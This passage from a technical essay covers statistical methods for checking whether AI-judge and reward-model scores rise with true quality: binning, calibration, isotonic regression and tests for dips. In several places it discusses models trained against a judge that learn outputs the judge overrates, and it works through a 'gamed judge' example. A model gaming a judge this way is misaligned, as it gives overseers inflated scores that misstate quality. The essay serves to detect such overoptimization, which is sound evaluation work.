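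The experiment covered 16 model configurations, some with reasoning switched on. Each configuration chose between every step of each ladder and 30 fixed statements from outside it, 20 times per pair, with the order of the two options reversed half the time. This gave 3,000 curves per configuration, each showing how often the model chose the ladder's statement at the seven steps. A curve passed if it never fell from one step to the next. The share of curves that passed averaged 59.5 percent across configurations and ranged from 10.1 to 80.1 percent.

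Yet when the models compared two steps of the same ladder side by side, they chose the better one 97.3 percent of the time. This is evidently easier than scoring each step on its own. So if a judge will score outputs one at a time in practice, the tester should have it score the steps one at a time too.

The study's "strict monotonicity" rule allows ties despite its name, so even a flat curve passes, yet a drop from 0.50 to 0.48 is enough to fail a curve. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1 percent, but only 58.0 percent of its curves had a statistically significant upward trend. For GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, the figures were 25.3 and 86.1 percent. A tester should therefore report how much the scores rise as well as the share of curves that never fall.

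GLM-4.5 Base, a model without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, had the lowest pass rate, at 10.1 percent. The researchers also used isotonic regression to fit two curves to each model's choices, one that could never fall and one that could never rise, and kept whichever fitted better. For GLM-4.5 Base, the better curve had an R² of 0.964, where 1 is a perfect fit. In the study's appendix, the researchers interpret this as a strong trend in the wrong direction, meaning that the model chose the ladder's statement less often as the statement became more desirable.

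Another result makes that interpretation doubtful. A test that looks only for upward trends was significant for 87.4 percent of the same model's curves. If that figure is right, most of the curves rose overall and failed because of small dips. Whichever explanation is correct, this method would give a perfect R² to a judge whose scores went up with every planted error, so a tester should fit the curve only in the direction the use requires.

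### Whether judges and people use the same scale

A judge can rank every step correctly and still misjudge how far apart they are. Asjad had a person and an AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate the usefulness of the raw and rewritten code in 20 pairs on a scale of 1 to 5. Their rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.77, and each preferred the rewritten version in at least 18 pairs. But the person's ratings averaged 3.00 for raw code and 4.25 for rewritten code, while the judge's averaged 1.30 and 4.75. The judge's gap of 3.45 points was 2.8 times the person's gap of 1.25, mostly because the judge rated the raw code lower.

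This evidence comes from one volunteer with no experience of reverse engineering. When four of the pairs came up a second time, the volunteer gave exactly the same rating only a quarter of the time. But the judge's gap was larger than the volunteer's in 17 of the 20 pairs, so a few odd ratings can't explain the difference. An experienced engineer might agree more with the judge. Someone choosing between the two versions could use either set of ratings, but the choice of ratings would matter to someone deciding whether the improvement is worth paying for. *LLM Judges as Raters* makes a similar distinction. It found that differences in severity mattered when people used the scores as absolute grades, but correcting for them did not demonstrably change which judges agreed best with people.

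*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared seven AI judges with people on 20 rating tasks involving summaries, conversations, chatbot answers and images. The researchers estimated each output's underlying quality from its ratings using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a student's ability from test answers. For each judge, they took the median estimated quality of the outputs it gave its highest rating, subtracted the median for those it gave its lowest, and divided the result by the same difference for human raters.

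This ratio ranged from 0.86 to 4.40, and was above 1 in 136 of the 140 combinations of judge and task. The researchers conclude that judges nearly always spread quality more widely than people do. But the method assumes that quality has the same overall spread for every rater, so a judge that rarely gives its highest or lowest rating can also get a large ratio.

Plotting each judge's estimates against the human ratings is more informative. All seven judges' curves rose with the human rating for the coherence of summaries, though with different slopes. The judges' curves flattened or fell for the visual quality of some edited images. A tester can rescale a judge that exaggerates differences, but a falling curve suggests that the judge is responding to something other than what people value.

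### Labeling by stratum

A tester has to label some of the highest-scoring outputs to find out whether they are good. Random sampling is inefficient, because only about 10 of every 1,000 outputs labeled will be in the top 1 percent of scores. It's better to divide the outputs into ranges of scores, called strata, and label a chosen number of randomly selected outputs from each.

In this example the tester has 1,000 labels to spend. The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error, in percentage points.

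| Stratum | True share of good outputs | Random labels | Standard error | Stratified labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 90% | 50% | 900 | 1.7 | 400 | 2.5 |
| Next 9% | 80% | 90 | 4.2 | 300 | 2.3 |
| Top 1% | 60% | 10 | 15.5 | 300 | 2.8 |

The number of labels a test needs depends on the size of the dip it has to detect. With 10 labels at the top, a tester could easily miss the fall from 80 to 60 percent, which is obvious with 300. The tester must score 30,000 outputs to get 300 in the top 1 percent, but scoring usually takes much less work than labeling.

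Averages for the whole pool now need weights. The correct overall share of good outputs is 0.90 × 50 + 0.09 × 80 + 0.01 × 60 = 52.8 percent, whereas an unweighted average of the 1,000 stratified labels would give 62 percent. The score-by-quality curve needs the same weights because high scorers are overrepresented at every level of quality, but the average quality within a stratum doesn't need them. Sampling high scorers more heavily gives more detail at the top but raises the standard error of the overall figure from 1.6 to 2.3 points.

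The choice of strata should depend on how the score will be used. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows a judge's error rates to differ between regions of the output space. The most important region to label is the one the score will select from. For best-of-64, about half the picks come from the top 1 percent of scores, so the tester could take half the labeled outputs from there. In that case, the tester should rank outputs within each prompt, as best-of-n does. Labelers should not see the scores, which could sway their judgment.

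## Binning scores and plotting average quality in each bin

Once a tester has gold labels, drawing the quality-by-score curve takes five steps:

1. Sort the labeled outputs by proxy score.
2. Cut the sorted list into bins, keeping outputs with the same score together.
3. Average the gold labels in each bin. If a bin combines strata with different sampling rates, weight each stratum by its true share of the pool.
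4. Calculate an interval around each average.
5. Plot each bin's average quality against its average score, and check whether the curve has the shape the use requires.

For graded labels, a 95 percent interval is roughly the bin's average plus or minus two standard errors, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the bin's labels divided by the square root of their number. For pass/fail labels in small bins, the Wilson interval works better. If all 10 answers in a bin are correct, the simpler formula gives an interval from 100 to 100 percent, while the Wilson interval runs from 72 to 100 percent. Both formulas assume independent labels, but answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together. If the data include several answers per question, the tester should compute the interval by resampling whole questions.

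Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and states its confidence in each answer, and a program checks which answers are correct.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 20 | 10% | 20% | 8–42% |
| 20–40% | 30 | 30% | 30% | 17–48% |
| 40–60% | 50 | 50% | 50% | 37–63% |
| 60–80% | 200 | 70% | 65% | 58–71% |
| 80–90% | 300 | 85% | 75% | 70–80% |
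| 90–95% | 200 | 92.5% | 85% | 79–89% |
| 95–98% | 150 | 96.5% | 90% | 84–94% |
| 98–100% | 50 | 99% | 60% | 46–72% |

The share correct rises to 90 percent, then falls to 60 percent among the 50 most confident answers.

### How the choice of bins can hide or create a dip

The table has narrow bins at the top because most of the answers are there. A tester who used five bins, each covering 20 points of confidence, would find 20, 30, 50, 65 and 80 percent of the answers in them correct. The dip would disappear because 700 of the 1,000 answers would be in one bin.

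Equal-count bins each hold the same number of answers. If answers are spread evenly within each row of the table, five bins of 200 have 51.5, 70, 75, 85 and 82.5 percent correct. The last bin now shows a small drop, which a tester could easily attribute to chance. With 20 bins of 50, the top bin has 60 percent correct and the three below it have about 90 percent.

But small bins also produce false dips. Suppose a proxy has no faults, and the share of correct answers rises steadily from 60 to 90 percent across its range. With 1,000 labels in five equal-count bins, at least one bin will be lower than the one before it a little over a quarter of the time. With 20 bins, about seven of the 19 steps from one bin to the next will be downward. Distinguishing a real dip from a false one requires a statistical test.

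The number of bins can change the plot drastically. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) plotted 92 days of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and got three very different pictures. Equal-count bins don't fully solve this, because many forecasts may share the value at the boundary between two bins. This problem is severe for AI judges that give whole-number scores. If 300 of 1,000 outputs score 8, bins of 200 have to split them, and the order of the data file may determine which bin each one goes in. It is better to give each whole-number score its own bin.

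Using more bins shows the curve in finer detail but makes each average noisier. For a smooth curve, Dimitriadis and colleagues show that the best number of equal-count bins grows as the cube root of the number of labels, so it only doubles when there are eight times as many labels. In their simulations, this meant about 10 bins for 1,000 labels. That is a sensible starting point for the curve as a whole, but a narrow dip at the top is not smooth, and ten equal-count bins would average the top 1 percent of scores with the next 9 percent. A tester whose users pick the best of 64 needs a separate bin for the highest scores.

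The tester should choose both the bins and the required shape of the curve before seeing the gold labels. Redrawing the curve with half and twice as many bins is still a useful check.

### Why a rising curve can be badly calibrated

When the proxy is a stated probability, the same plot is called a reliability diagram. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, where the share correct equals the stated confidence. Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the distance from the diagonal into one number:

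ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) × |average confidence in bin k − share correct in bin k|,

where nₖ is the number of answers in bin k and n is the total. For the table above, ECE is 8.6 percentage points. With the five equal-width bins it is also 8.6 points, although they hide the dip. The model is overconfident in all four of the top rows, so combining them doesn't make any errors cancel. Had 48 of the 50 most confident answers been correct instead of 30, there would be no dip, but ECE would still be 6.8 points. The statistic gives those 50 answers only a twentieth of the weight, so it is a poor way to look for a fault at the top.

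A score can rank cases perfectly and still be badly calibrated. In a simulation by Dimitriadis and colleagues, the true chance of the event was the square root of the stated probability. Events with a stated probability of 25 percent happened half the time, and those with 64 percent happened 80 percent of the time. This doesn't affect ranking, but a user who acts only when the stated probability passes 50 percent will miss many cases where the true chance is above 50 percent. Many reward models give scores such as −3 or 12, which are not probabilities. Their curves can be monotone, but their calibration is undefined until someone converts the scores to a scale of quality.

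Perfect calibration guarantees a rising curve, since the share correct then equals the stated confidence at every level. A small calibration error doesn't guarantee one, because a dip may affect too few cases to raise the error much. Even a perfectly calibrated model's confidence can be useless for choosing between answers. If the model stated 72.8 percent, the overall share correct, for all 1,000 answers, its ECE would be zero, but every answer would have the same confidence.

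### An estimator that assumes a rising curve

ECE tends to be too high when labels are few and the model is well calibrated. It adds up the sizes of the gaps, so chance errors in opposite directions don't cancel. In a bin of 10 answers that each have an 80 percent chance of being correct, the share correct will differ from 80 percent by about 10 percentage points on average.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias in calibration error estimates by simulating models whose true calibration error they knew. They fitted the simulations to ten real image classifiers. Equal-count bins gave less biased estimates than the more common equal-width bins. Image classifiers are usually very confident, so equal-width bins put most cases in the top bins and leave a handful in each of the others. Detecting a calibration error of 2 percent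 took more than 10,000 labels, and with fewer than 500 labels the error had to be above 10 percent.

One proposed estimator chooses the number of bins automatically. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds one at a time as long as the averages never fall from one bin to the next. At the first fall, it goes back to the previous number of bins and computes the calibration error from those. In realistic simulations, its average bias was about a third smaller than that of the best existing alternative, although the alternative did better for perfectly calibrated models.

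When the procedure is applied to the 1,000 answers above, the share correct falls from 85 to 82.5 percent at five bins, so the procedure returns to four. Those four bins have 54, 73, 81 and 83 percent correct. Because the rule discards every set of bins that contains a dip, the final bins would show no dip on any dataset, so the method can't show that a curve is monotone.

Roelofs and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. They argue that, with infinite data, a classifier trained by maximum likelihood should have a rising calibration curve, so observed dips come from small samples or from differences between the training and test data. That is reasonable for the image classifiers they studied. The argument is much weaker for an AI judge that wasn't fitted to the gold labels, and weaker still when a model has been trained against the judge's scores and its outputs have changed. For those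 proxies, the test has to check whether the curve rises.

### Pooling adjacent violators

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm is the standard way to compute an isotonic regression, the best-fitting curve that never falls. It goes through the bins in order of score, and whenever a bin has a lower average than the one before it, it merges the two and gives them their combined average. It repeats this until no bin's average is lower than the one before.

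The gamed judge from the 1,000-output example has bin averages of 0, 1, 2 and 0.67, with 480, 300, 190 and 30 outputs. Only the last bin has a lower average than the bin before it. Merging it with the third bin gives an average of (190 × 2 + 30 × 0.67)/220 = 1.82. This is above the second bin's average of 1, so the algorithm stops, and the fitted curve is 0, 1, 1.82, 1.82.

The best-fitting curve here is the one with the smallest total squared distance from the bin averages, with each bin weighted by its number of outputs. That total is 46.1 for the merged curve. It would be 53.3 if we left the third bin at 2 and raised the last one to match.

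One merge can cause another. If 600 outputs had scored 4, with the same average of 0.67, the merged average would be 0.987. That is below the second bin's average of 1, so all three bins would merge, with an average of 0.991. The fitted curve would then be flat from a score of 2 upward.

Dimitriadis and colleagues use this algorithm to draw reliability diagrams without choosing any bins. They start with each distinct forecast value as its own bin and let the algorithm merge bins, so anyone who repeats the analysis on the same data gets the same result. One of the Niamey forecasts used 52 runs of a weather model and gave the share of runs with rain as the probability of rain. The algorithm merged all forecasts in which 9 to 20 runs had rain, and it rained after 12.5 percent of them. It also merged those in which 21 to 42 runs had rain, and it rained after 48.1 percent of them.

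The diagrams can include a consistency band or a confidence band. A consistency band surrounds the diagonal and shows where the curve would usually fall if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. A confidence band surrounds the fitted curve and shows its uncertainty. A tester who wants to know the quality of outputs at a given score needs the confidence band, because many proxies have no diagonal to compare with.

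The fitted curve also separates a forecast's calibration from its discrimination, or ability to tell cases apart. Dimitriadis and colleagues start with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. They then replace each forecast with its fitted value, and the resulting drop in the score measures miscalibration. Discrimination is how much lower the fitted forecasts score than a constant forecast of the overall rate of rain. Two of the Niamey forecasts had almost the same miscalibration, 0.018 and 0.017, but discrimination of 0.030 and 0.056. The second forecast was therefore much more useful, which comparing calibration alone would not have shown.

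In simulations, the isotonic curve was closer to the truth than every binning scheme tested, except when the true curve was nearly flat. But every simulated forecast had a rising true curve. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021), which extends the method from yes-or-no events to quality on any numerical scale, explains that the fitted curve is sure to approach the true curve only if the true curve never falls. Where the true curve does fall, the diagram has a horizontal stretch.

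More labels don't fix this. With a million outputs in the same proportions as the gamed judge's 1,000, the fitted quality at a score of 4 would still be 1.82, and the real average would still be 0.67. Someone who relied on the fitted curve and released only the top-scoring outputs would get just over a third of the quality they expected. The flat stretch in the curve could be a sign of a problem, but a harmless plateau or a little noise would look the same.

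The raw bin averages have to appear beside the fitted curve, with their intervals and the number of outputs in each bin. Dimitriadis and colleagues write that practitioners routinely dismiss falling estimates as artifacts. For weather forecasts that is usually right, because the weather doesn't change in response to the forecast. But a model trained on a judge's scores may have learned to produce outputs that the judge overrates, and those outputs will be at the top of the scale. Merging bins can still be a reasonable way to act on a test result, as long as the tester has seen what is being merged.

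### What happens when a judge has more candidates

Some evaluators use an AI judge's confidence to decide when to trust its choice. In 2024, Jung, Brahman and Choi published a way to do this when the judge compares two answers. Their method uses labeled cases to find a confidence threshold above which the judge agrees with people as often as the user requires. The judge abstains below that threshold. The method works best if agreement rises steadily with confidence.

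Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, tested whether this holds when the judge has to pick the best of 5, 10 or 20 answers. They used four public datasets of human preferences, with about 3,000 cases for each combination of dataset and number of answers. They ran the judge five times with different worked examples in the prompt, averaged the probabilities it gave to each answer, and used the highest average as the confidence score.

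They then set 20 evenly spaced thresholds from the highest observed confidence to the lowest. For each threshold they calculated the agreement rate, which is how often the judge's choice matched the human one among all cases with at least that confidence. With thresholds λ₁ > λ₂ > … > λ₂₀ and agreement rates a₁ to a₂₀, the ranking loss is

(number of pairs i < j with aᵢ < aⱼ)/190.

The loss is the share of the 190 threshold pairs in which the stricter threshold has the lower agreement. It is 0 for a perfectly ordered curve and about 0.5 for a random one.

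When Qwen2.5-72B judged summaries from the TL;DR dataset, the loss was 0.14 with 5 candidates, 0.24 with 10 and 0.34 with 20, so about a third of the pairs were in the wrong order with 20 candidates. The loss rose with the number of candidates for all 24 combinations of six judges and four datasets. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.25 with 5 candidates and from 0.27 to 0.47 with 20.

Li and colleagues attribute this to dilution. The judge's probabilities must add up to 1, so adding candidates leaves less for each. Lowering every confidence equally would not change their order, so the damage must come from lowering some more than others. Dilution is uneven in their simulation because each extra candidate has a 20 percent chance of being a serious rival to the best one, so some cases have many rivals and others few.

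The gold labels may also be partly responsible. When a dataset had too few answers to a question, other language models wrote more, and people never compared these with the human favorite. The researchers tried to keep the added answers from being better than the favorite, but if one was better, a judge that correctly preferred it would be marked wrong. This could happen more often with 20 candidates.

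Their remedy has two stages. In the first, the judge ranks all the candidates and keeps a shortlist. The researchers use labeled cases to set the shortlist's length so that it includes the human favorite at least 90 percent of the time. In the second stage, the judge picks from the shortlist, and its confidence is now the margin between its top two candidates. If the margin is too small, the judge abstains. With an error limit of 10 percent at each stage, the intended agreement with people is at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent.

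The ranking loss was at most 0.08 at either stage. For Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR with 20 candidates, it was 0.04 for creating the shortlist and 0.02 for choosing from it. But these figures aren't directly comparable with the original 0.34. In the first stage, a case counts as agreement if the human favorite is anywhere on the shortlist. The second stage uses a different measure of confidence, and its figure excludes cases where the favorite wasn't on the shortlist.

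A fairer comparison used the same kind of margin with and without a shortlist. With 10 candidates, the same judge reached the 81 percent target in 95.8 percent of 1,000 random splits of the TL;DR data when it used a shortlist, and in 72.6 percent when it didn't. It also accepted more cases with the shortlist, 64 percent against 50. The shortlist helped, but a disordered curve may not explain every missed target. The search for a threshold starts at the strictest one and stops at the first failure, so a dip in agreement should mainly end the search early, and the judge then accepts fewer cases. Some misses probably come from chance differences between the half of the data used to set the threshold and the half used to test it.

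The ranking loss can miss a local dip when used to test monotonicity, because each agreement rate includes every case above its threshold. Suppose four equal-sized groups of cases, ordered from least to most confident, have agreement of 50, 70, 60 and 95 percent. From the strictest threshold to the loosest, the cumulative rates are 95, 77.5, 75 and 68.75 percent. These rates are in perfect order, so the loss is 0, even though the third group has lower agreement than the second. That may be fine for someone who accepts every case above a threshold, but anyone who wants to know how far to trust a case with a particular confidence needs separate bins.

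The strictest thresholds may also include very few cases. If only one case has the highest confidence and the judge gets it wrong, the agreement rate at that threshold is 0. If the other rates are above 0, all 19 pairs that include this threshold are then in the wrong order, which alone makes the loss 0.10. Such chance errors are unlikely to explain a rise in all 24 combinations, but they could easily distort any one of them.

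### Predicting scores at the ends of the scale

A model can also predict how a judge will score its answer, which would save the cost of asking the judge. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model not trained as an assistant. It answered open-ended questions and predicted the scores from 0 to 9 that GPT-5.4 would give each answer for five attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness. Its predictions were better than chance, but closer for answers with middling scores than for those with very high or low ones.

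The researchers then trained the model on 160 examples, alternating between rewarding good answers with accurate predictions and teaching it the judge's actual scores. For the teaching phase, they drew answers from all parts of the scale, because most answers had middling scores. After training, the predictions were about equally accurate across the scale. When the researchers drew answers at random instead, agreement, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.009 to 0.024 lower on the four benchmarks. Drawing from the whole scale helped a little, though each figure comes from a single training run.

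The weakness at the ends is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers grouped answers by the judge's score instead of the model's prediction. Any uncertain forecaster does worst on extreme outcomes when cases are grouped by outcome. Suppose a judge gives equal numbers of 3s, 5s and 7s, and a model that can't tell the answers apart predicts 5 every time. Its predictions are calibrated, since the answers average 5, but its error is 0 for the answers scored 5 and 2 for the others. To find out whether high predictions deserve trust, a tester has to group answers by predicted score. The results also don't show how well the predictions track quality as people see it, because the target was another model's score.

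### What pass/fail verdicts conceal

A judge that only passes or fails outputs gives a curve with two points, which can't show a plateau or a dip between them. If the gamed judge passed everything it scored 3 or 4 and failed the rest, the average quality would be 0.38 for failed outputs and 1.82 for passed ones. You couldn't pick out the 30 top-scoring outputs, most of them worthless, among the passes.

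Changes over time can disappear in the same way. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) treats each verdict as the result of comparing a hidden score with a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 5 and every score's distance from it triples during training, so that a 6 becomes an 8 and a 4 becomes a 2. The failed outputs now score much lower, but no verdict has changed. If the judge also had a "partly met" grade for scores between 3 and 5, the output that fell from 4 to 2 would lose that grade.

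Cole proves that, when the hidden scores follow a normal distribution, adding a third grade to pass and fail is enough to reveal any such stretch. He checked this on answers to mathematics and science questions that an AI judge had graded on seven criteria. He fitted a statistical model to the grades and used it to stretch the hidden scores for one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5. None of the 14 stretches changed the distribution of pass/fail verdicts. With three grades, a test could detect each one at least 96.5 percent of the time from 1,024 outputs. The test relied on exact knowledge of both distributions, which a real tester would not have.

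It's better to ask a judge for at least three grades and keep them, but more grades can't reveal every change. If training makes answers sound more authoritative, and this raises the score on each criterion in the same proportions as a real improvement would, the grades will look the same as if the model had improved. Cole constructed two sets of results with identical three-grade tables but predicted shares of correct answers that differed by 18 percentage points. Four searches through real outputs found no exact case of this, so it may be rare in ordinary training. A tester could detect it only by collecting new gold labels.

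## Testing whether a dip in the curve is real

Some dips are so large that they don't need a statistical test. In the confidence table above, the share of correct answers fell from 90 percent of 150 answers to 60 percent of the next 50. That fall is about four times its standard error, which almost never happens by chance. Most dips are harder to judge. Suppose a tester sorts 1,000 outputs by proxy score into five bins of 200, and a program checks whether each output passes.

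| Bin | Passes | Share | Change from previous bin | Standard error of change | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 42% | | | |
| 2 | 116 | 58% | +16 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 142 | 71% | +13 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 160 | 80% | +9 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 144 | 72% | −8 | 4.3 | −1.9 |

Here z is the change divided by its standard error. If two bins have the same true quality, z is above 1.645 about 5 percent of the time and below −1.645 equally often.

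A tester might want to know whether quality tends to rise with the score, whether it falls anywhere, or whether it rises at every step. Each question needs its own test, but people often run one test and report the result as if they had run another. This example shows overwhelming evidence of an upward trend, weak evidence of a fall, and no evidence of a rise at every step.

You can't tell whether a dip is real just by looking at the plot. Suppose quality really rises by 2 points from one bin to the next, and each bin's pass rate has a standard error of 4 points, which is what 100 labels give when 80 percent of outputs pass. The difference between the bins then has a standard error of 5.7 points, so they appear in the wrong order 36 percent of the time. With 1,600 labels per bin, this falls to 8 percent. Checking whether the error bars overlap can lead to the opposite mistake, missing a real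 dip, because two 95 percent intervals of equal width that just touch already correspond to a z of 2.8.

### Testing for an upward trend

The Cochran-Armitage test is the usual trend test for pass/fail labels. The tester numbers the bins −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, multiplies each number by the count of passes in that bin, and adds the results. Here the sum is −168 − 116 + 0 + 160 + 288 = 164. With an overall pass rate of 0.646, the sum would have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √(0.646 × 0.354 × 2,000) = 21.4 if the score were unrelated to quality. So z is 164/21.4, or about 7.7.

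The Jonckheere-Terpstra test is a similar test for graded labels. It takes every pair of outputs from different bins, counts the pairs in which the higher-scoring output is better, and subtracts the number in which it is worse. With pass/fail labels and equal bins, its z is practically the same as the Cochran-Armitage test's.

A z of 7.7 rules out a proxy unrelated to quality, but it is weak evidence about the top bin. If only 50 percent of the outputs there had passed, a fall of 30 points, the trend test would still give a z of 3.5. A trend can be significant even when the pass rate drops in the top bin, much as a correlation can still be high.

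A trend test can also miss an effect when the curve dips at the highest dose. *Claiming trend in toxicological and pharmacological dose-response studies* (Hothorn, 2020) reanalyzes a 13-week study in which rats received a chromium compound at five doses. Blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, rose with dose but fell at the highest dose to nearly the level in untreated rats. A straight-line trend test gave p = 0.905, where p is the chance of a result at least this strong if there is no real effect. Comparing the untreated rats with the average of the two highest-dose groups gave a p below 0.0001.

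Hothorn notes that toxicologists sometimes refuse to claim a trend when there is a significant downturn at high doses. One approach is to require both a significant trend and a significant difference between the highest dose and no dose. This requirement is too weak for most proxies. In the example, the top bin beats the bottom bin by 30 points, but a user who selects the highest scorers needs to know whether it also beats the fourth bin. In some mutation tests, however, toxicologists want to claim a trend despite a downturn, so they ignore the doses beyond the peak. A tester can do the same with a proxy only if nobody will use the scores beyond the peak.

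### Testing for a fall

The simplest way to look for a fall is to test each step separately. The last step has a z of −1.9 and a one-sided p of about 0.03. But the tester would have reported a fall at any of the four steps, which raises the chance of a false positive. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons, giving 0.12. Holm's method gives the same answer here because it also multiplies the smallest p-value by four. If the tester had decided beforehand to examine only the last step, perhaps because users will select from the top bin, 0.03 would need no correction.

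It is also possible to test the whole curve at once, by comparing the raw shares with their isotonic regression, which never falls:

1. Fit the isotonic curve. Here it merges the last two bins and gives 42, 58, 71, 76 and 76 percent.
2. Measure how much better the raw shares fit the labels. The usual measure is the likelihood-ratio statistic, which is twice the difference in log-likelihood. Here it is 3.5.
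3. Simulate thousands of datasets in which the isotonic curve is the truth, with 200 labels per bin, and repeat the first two steps on each. This is a bootstrap.
4. Take the share of simulated datasets with a statistic of at least 3.5 as the p-value.

The result is about 0.03, close to the uncorrected figure for the last step. The simulation treats the earlier rises as real, so it seldom produces false dips at those steps. That's reasonable here because the first two rises are large. If the true curve were nearly flat, the fitted curve would exaggerate its rises, and the test would produce too many false positives.

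The traditional approach avoids this by assuming the worst case, a completely flat curve, where false dips are most common. The statistic then follows a mixture of chi-squared distributions, which gives p = 0.28 for the example. Al Mohamad, Goeman and colleagues (2018) prove in *Adaptive Critical Value for Constrained Likelihood Ratio Testing* that a simpler test is also valid for normally distributed data. It uses a single chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of merges in the isotonic fit. The example has one merge, which gives p = 0.06. They find that this test is usually better than the traditional one at detecting a few violations, so it suits a tester worried about the top of the scale.

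These p-values range from 0.03 to 0.28 for the same 1,000 labels, which is a good reason to choose the test in advance and to report the size of the dip. The 95 percent interval for the last step runs from a fall of 16 points to a rise of 0.3, so the data don't show whether the curve really falls at the top.

*Decomposition with Monotone B-splines* (2024) describes a similar test that doesn't use bins. It splits a smooth fitted curve into a rising part and a falling part. To simulate data without a dip, it adds each output's original error, multiplied by a random number, to the rising part. This keeps the simulated noise larger where the original noise was larger.

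Colombi and Forcina (2014), in *Testing order restrictions in contingency tables*, combine the tests for a trend and for a fall to classify a curve as flat, rising or violating the expected order. They warn that a curve can violate the expected order substantially even when there is strong evidence that it isn't flat. In the example, the likelihood-ratio statistic for the raw shares against a flat line is 77.3. The isotonic curve's improvement on the flat line accounts for 73.8 of this, and the dip accounts for the other 3.5. Their basic procedure would classify this curve as rising, since the 3.5 isn't significant against a flat curve. They also offer a version with a stricter limit on the dip, which suits a tester who would rather miss a good proxy than approve a bad one.

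### Testing for a rise at every step

Failing to find a dip does not show that the curve rises. With 20 labels per bin, almost any proxy would pass. In *Monotonicity in asset returns* (2010), Patton and Timmermann raise this objection to tests that start by assuming a rising curve. They were studying financial theories, such as the prediction that Treasury bills with longer maturities earn higher returns. Between 1964 and 2001, 11-month bills earned significantly more than two-month bills, but returns dipped between the nine-month and ten-month bills, which comparing only the two ends would have missed.

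The null hypothesis of their "monotonic relation" test is that the curve is flat or falling, and the alternative is that it rises at every step. The test statistic is the smallest step, usually divided by its standard error. A bootstrap estimates how large this statistic would be if the curve were flat.

Romano and Wolf (2013), in *Testing for monotonicity in expected asset returns*, found a serious problem with this test. It leaves out curves that rise in some places and are flat or falling in others, which are the ones a proxy tester worries about. If five equal-sized bins have the same true quality, they come out in perfect order once in 120 times. A test that allows a 5 percent error rate for flat curves therefore has a cutoff below zero, and can declare that a curve always rises when the data contain a dip.

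In one simulation, nine steps rose and the tenth was flat, but the test wrongly concluded that all ten rose in up to about 70 percent of runs. When the nine rises are large, those steps pass easily, so the result depends on whether the flat step clears a very low cutoff. With ten independent steps, the error rate can reach 0.05^(1/10), or about 74 percent.

Patton and Timmermann's test is still suitable when there is good reason to believe that a curve either rises throughout or never rises, but there usually isn't for a proxy under optimization. Romano and Wolf recommend safer tests, the simplest of which requires every step to be significantly positive by itself. With large samples, this means each step's z-statistic must be above 1.645. The test needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because a curve that doesn't always rise has at least one flat or falling step, and that step has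 at most a 5 percent chance of passing.

In the example, the first three steps pass and the last one doesn't. But even a perfect proxy often fails this test. If each of four steps has an 80 percent chance of passing, all four pass at most about 41 percent of the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting a single rise from 80 to 82 percent requires about 4,800 labels in each bin. Fewer, wider bins make the steps larger and easier to confirm, but they can hide a narrow dip.

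This test is stricter than necessary for the many uses that can tolerate a plateau. Romano and Wolf say it is not clear how to set up a test that would establish that a curve never falls. No finite sample can distinguish a level step from a minute fall. A practical alternative is to choose a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points, and require the data to rule out a larger fall at every step. In the example, the lower one-sided 95 percent confidence limit for the last step is a fall of 15 points, so this proxy fails. If the top two bins both had a true pass rate of 80 percent, the tester would need about 790 labels in each to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a fall of more than 5 points.

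### The two-lines test

Many researchers look for a reversal by fitting a quadratic curve, which has a single peak or trough. *Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) shows that this is unreliable. A quadratic fitted to data from a logarithmic curve, which never stops rising, can show a false peak, and under some realistic conditions it does so every time.

His alternative is to split the data at a breakpoint and fit a straight line to each side. The curve reverses if the two slopes have opposite signs and each is significant. The lines don't have to meet, and the true curve doesn't have to be straight, because each line only estimates the average slope on its side.

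The choice of breakpoint affects how easily the test detects a real reversal. The software package *twolines* first fits a smooth curve and finds its most extreme interior point. It then moves the breakpoint to strengthen the weaker line at the expense of the stronger one, which Simonsohn calls the "Robin Hood" procedure. In the five-bin example, a second line covering the fourth and fifth bins has a slope with a z of −1.9 and a two-sided p of 0.06, so the fall is again not quite significant.

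Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, applies the two-lines test to a published claim that moderate use of AI makes people most creative. In a survey, 188 workers rated their AI use from 1 to 7, and their supervisors rated their creativity. A quadratic fit peaked at an AI use of 4.5, but the two-lines test found no significant reversal (p = 0.81).

The decline came from the data at the low end of the scale. Creativity rose steeply among the 38 percent of workers who rated their AI use from 1 to just under 2, while fewer than 10 percent rated it 6 or above. A quadratic can't rise steeply and then stay level, so the fitted curve had to turn downward. When Simonsohn removed the workers with the lowest AI use, the downturn disappeared. Proxy scores are often just as unevenly distributed, with few outputs at the top, so a quadratic fit could easily show overoptimization that isn't there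 or miss real overoptimization.

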